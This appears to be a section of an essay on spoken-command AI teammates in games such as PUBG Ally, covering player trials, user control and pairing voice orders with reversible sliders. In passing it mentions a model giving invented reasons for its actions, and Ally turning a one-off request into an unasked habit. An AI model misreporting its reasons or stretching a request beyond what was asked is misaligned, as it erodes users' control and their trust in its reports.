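Companies have tested talking teammates on far more people, but mainly to find out whether players like them. The largest test so far was a two-week public trial in June 2026 of PUBG Ally, a companion in KRAFTON's shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology, interviewed two of Ally's developers in *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally* (2026). A language model with two billion weights runs on the player's own computer, where it interprets speech and selects Ally's actions. A behaviour tree handles aiming, movement and immediate reactions in combat. KRAFTON tried larger models on remote servers, but the replies often came too late.

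To keep the problem manageable, the developers limited Ally to one map and a fixed list of items. Before the model makes a claim about the match, it is supposed to look up the facts in the game, such as how many bullets it has left. This should prevent some invented reasons like those GPT-4o gave in the greenhouse, but it doesn't ensure that Ally does what the player asked.

KRAFTON rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with versions of Ally, its AI teammate for PUBG, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* (2026). The company had built a score for how good a teammate Ally was from measurements of its speech and actions. The testers' rankings of the versions differed greatly from those based on the score, so KRAFTON kept adjusting the score to fit their preferences. *AI for Games in the Foundation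 Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper on the system that covers nearly 39,000 sessions and reports a 25.1-point margin in Ally's favour on whether players would recommend it.

That is good evidence that many players enjoyed Ally, but they could have enjoyed it because it needed few orders. NVIDIA's launch page promotes Ally's ability to loot, fight and find its way around on its own initiative. Players may recommend Ally for its conversation, its shooting or its obedience. The early complaints are also inconclusive. Allan (2026), in *I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce*, found players highly sceptical, but this was on the day the trial opened, when few could have spent much time with Ally.

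Players can enjoy Ally's memory even when it gives them less control. One tester asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches it found one without being asked. The developers describe this as one of the moments that made Ally feel like a lasting teammate. If the player always wants a Beryl, this saves them effort. But if they wanted one only for that match, Ally has turned a temporary request into a habit, which the player may not notice or know how to undo.

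Ubisoft's Teammates, an experimental shooting game in which players give spoken orders to AI squadmates, offers less evidence. Luo and colleagues report a closed test with a few hundred players, but no controlled study of the outcome. Players' reports of feeling in control would not be enough to show that they were, since some BRIDGE users reported changes that had not happened.

### Keeping the buttons

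Developers can offer both words and buttons. Adaptive Command does, so an expert whose instruction fails can still move the units by hand. AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) describes a similar division in *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. A language model turns voice commands into a plan for the squad, while the game's existing software handles movement. Each squad member can therefore keep moving sensibly while the model interprets the command.

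Manual controls are especially useful for correcting mistakes. Shneiderman describes a 1999 study of three dictation programs. Novices tried to fix errors by speaking, which sometimes took up to 22 steps because the programs misheard the corrections too. More experienced users had learned to switch to the keyboard. Likewise, a football player whose instruction "a bit less" has just failed would do better with a slider than with another instruction.

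A football game could combine spoken orders with on-screen controls by having an order move a slider that the player can see. When the player says "defend a bit more for now", the defence slider moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and a timer beside it shows when it will move back. The player can drag the slider further or cancel the timer. This removes much of the guesswork about "a bit" and "for now", and it meets Shneiderman's demand for small, visible and reversible actions. The player also learns what the team can adjust. If they say "help Silva at the back" and no slider moves, they can tell that the order had no effect.

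Adaptive Command asks for approval before it changes the strategy. This prevents surprises but takes time and attention, as clarification questions do. Shneiderman warned that such requests can annoy people and break their concentration. A slider that moves at once and is easy to move back would remove the need to ask about changes the team can reverse.

Some people can't realistically use buttons. Despite doubts about speech, Shneiderman expected it to become more common among blind people and people who have difficulty using their hands. For a player who can't operate a controller, a spoken order that works seven times in eight is a large gain in control, even if a hotkey would be faster for other players. Ma and colleagues claim that Adaptive Command particularly benefits players with disabilities, but they grouped their 12 participants only by skill, so their results don't test the claim.
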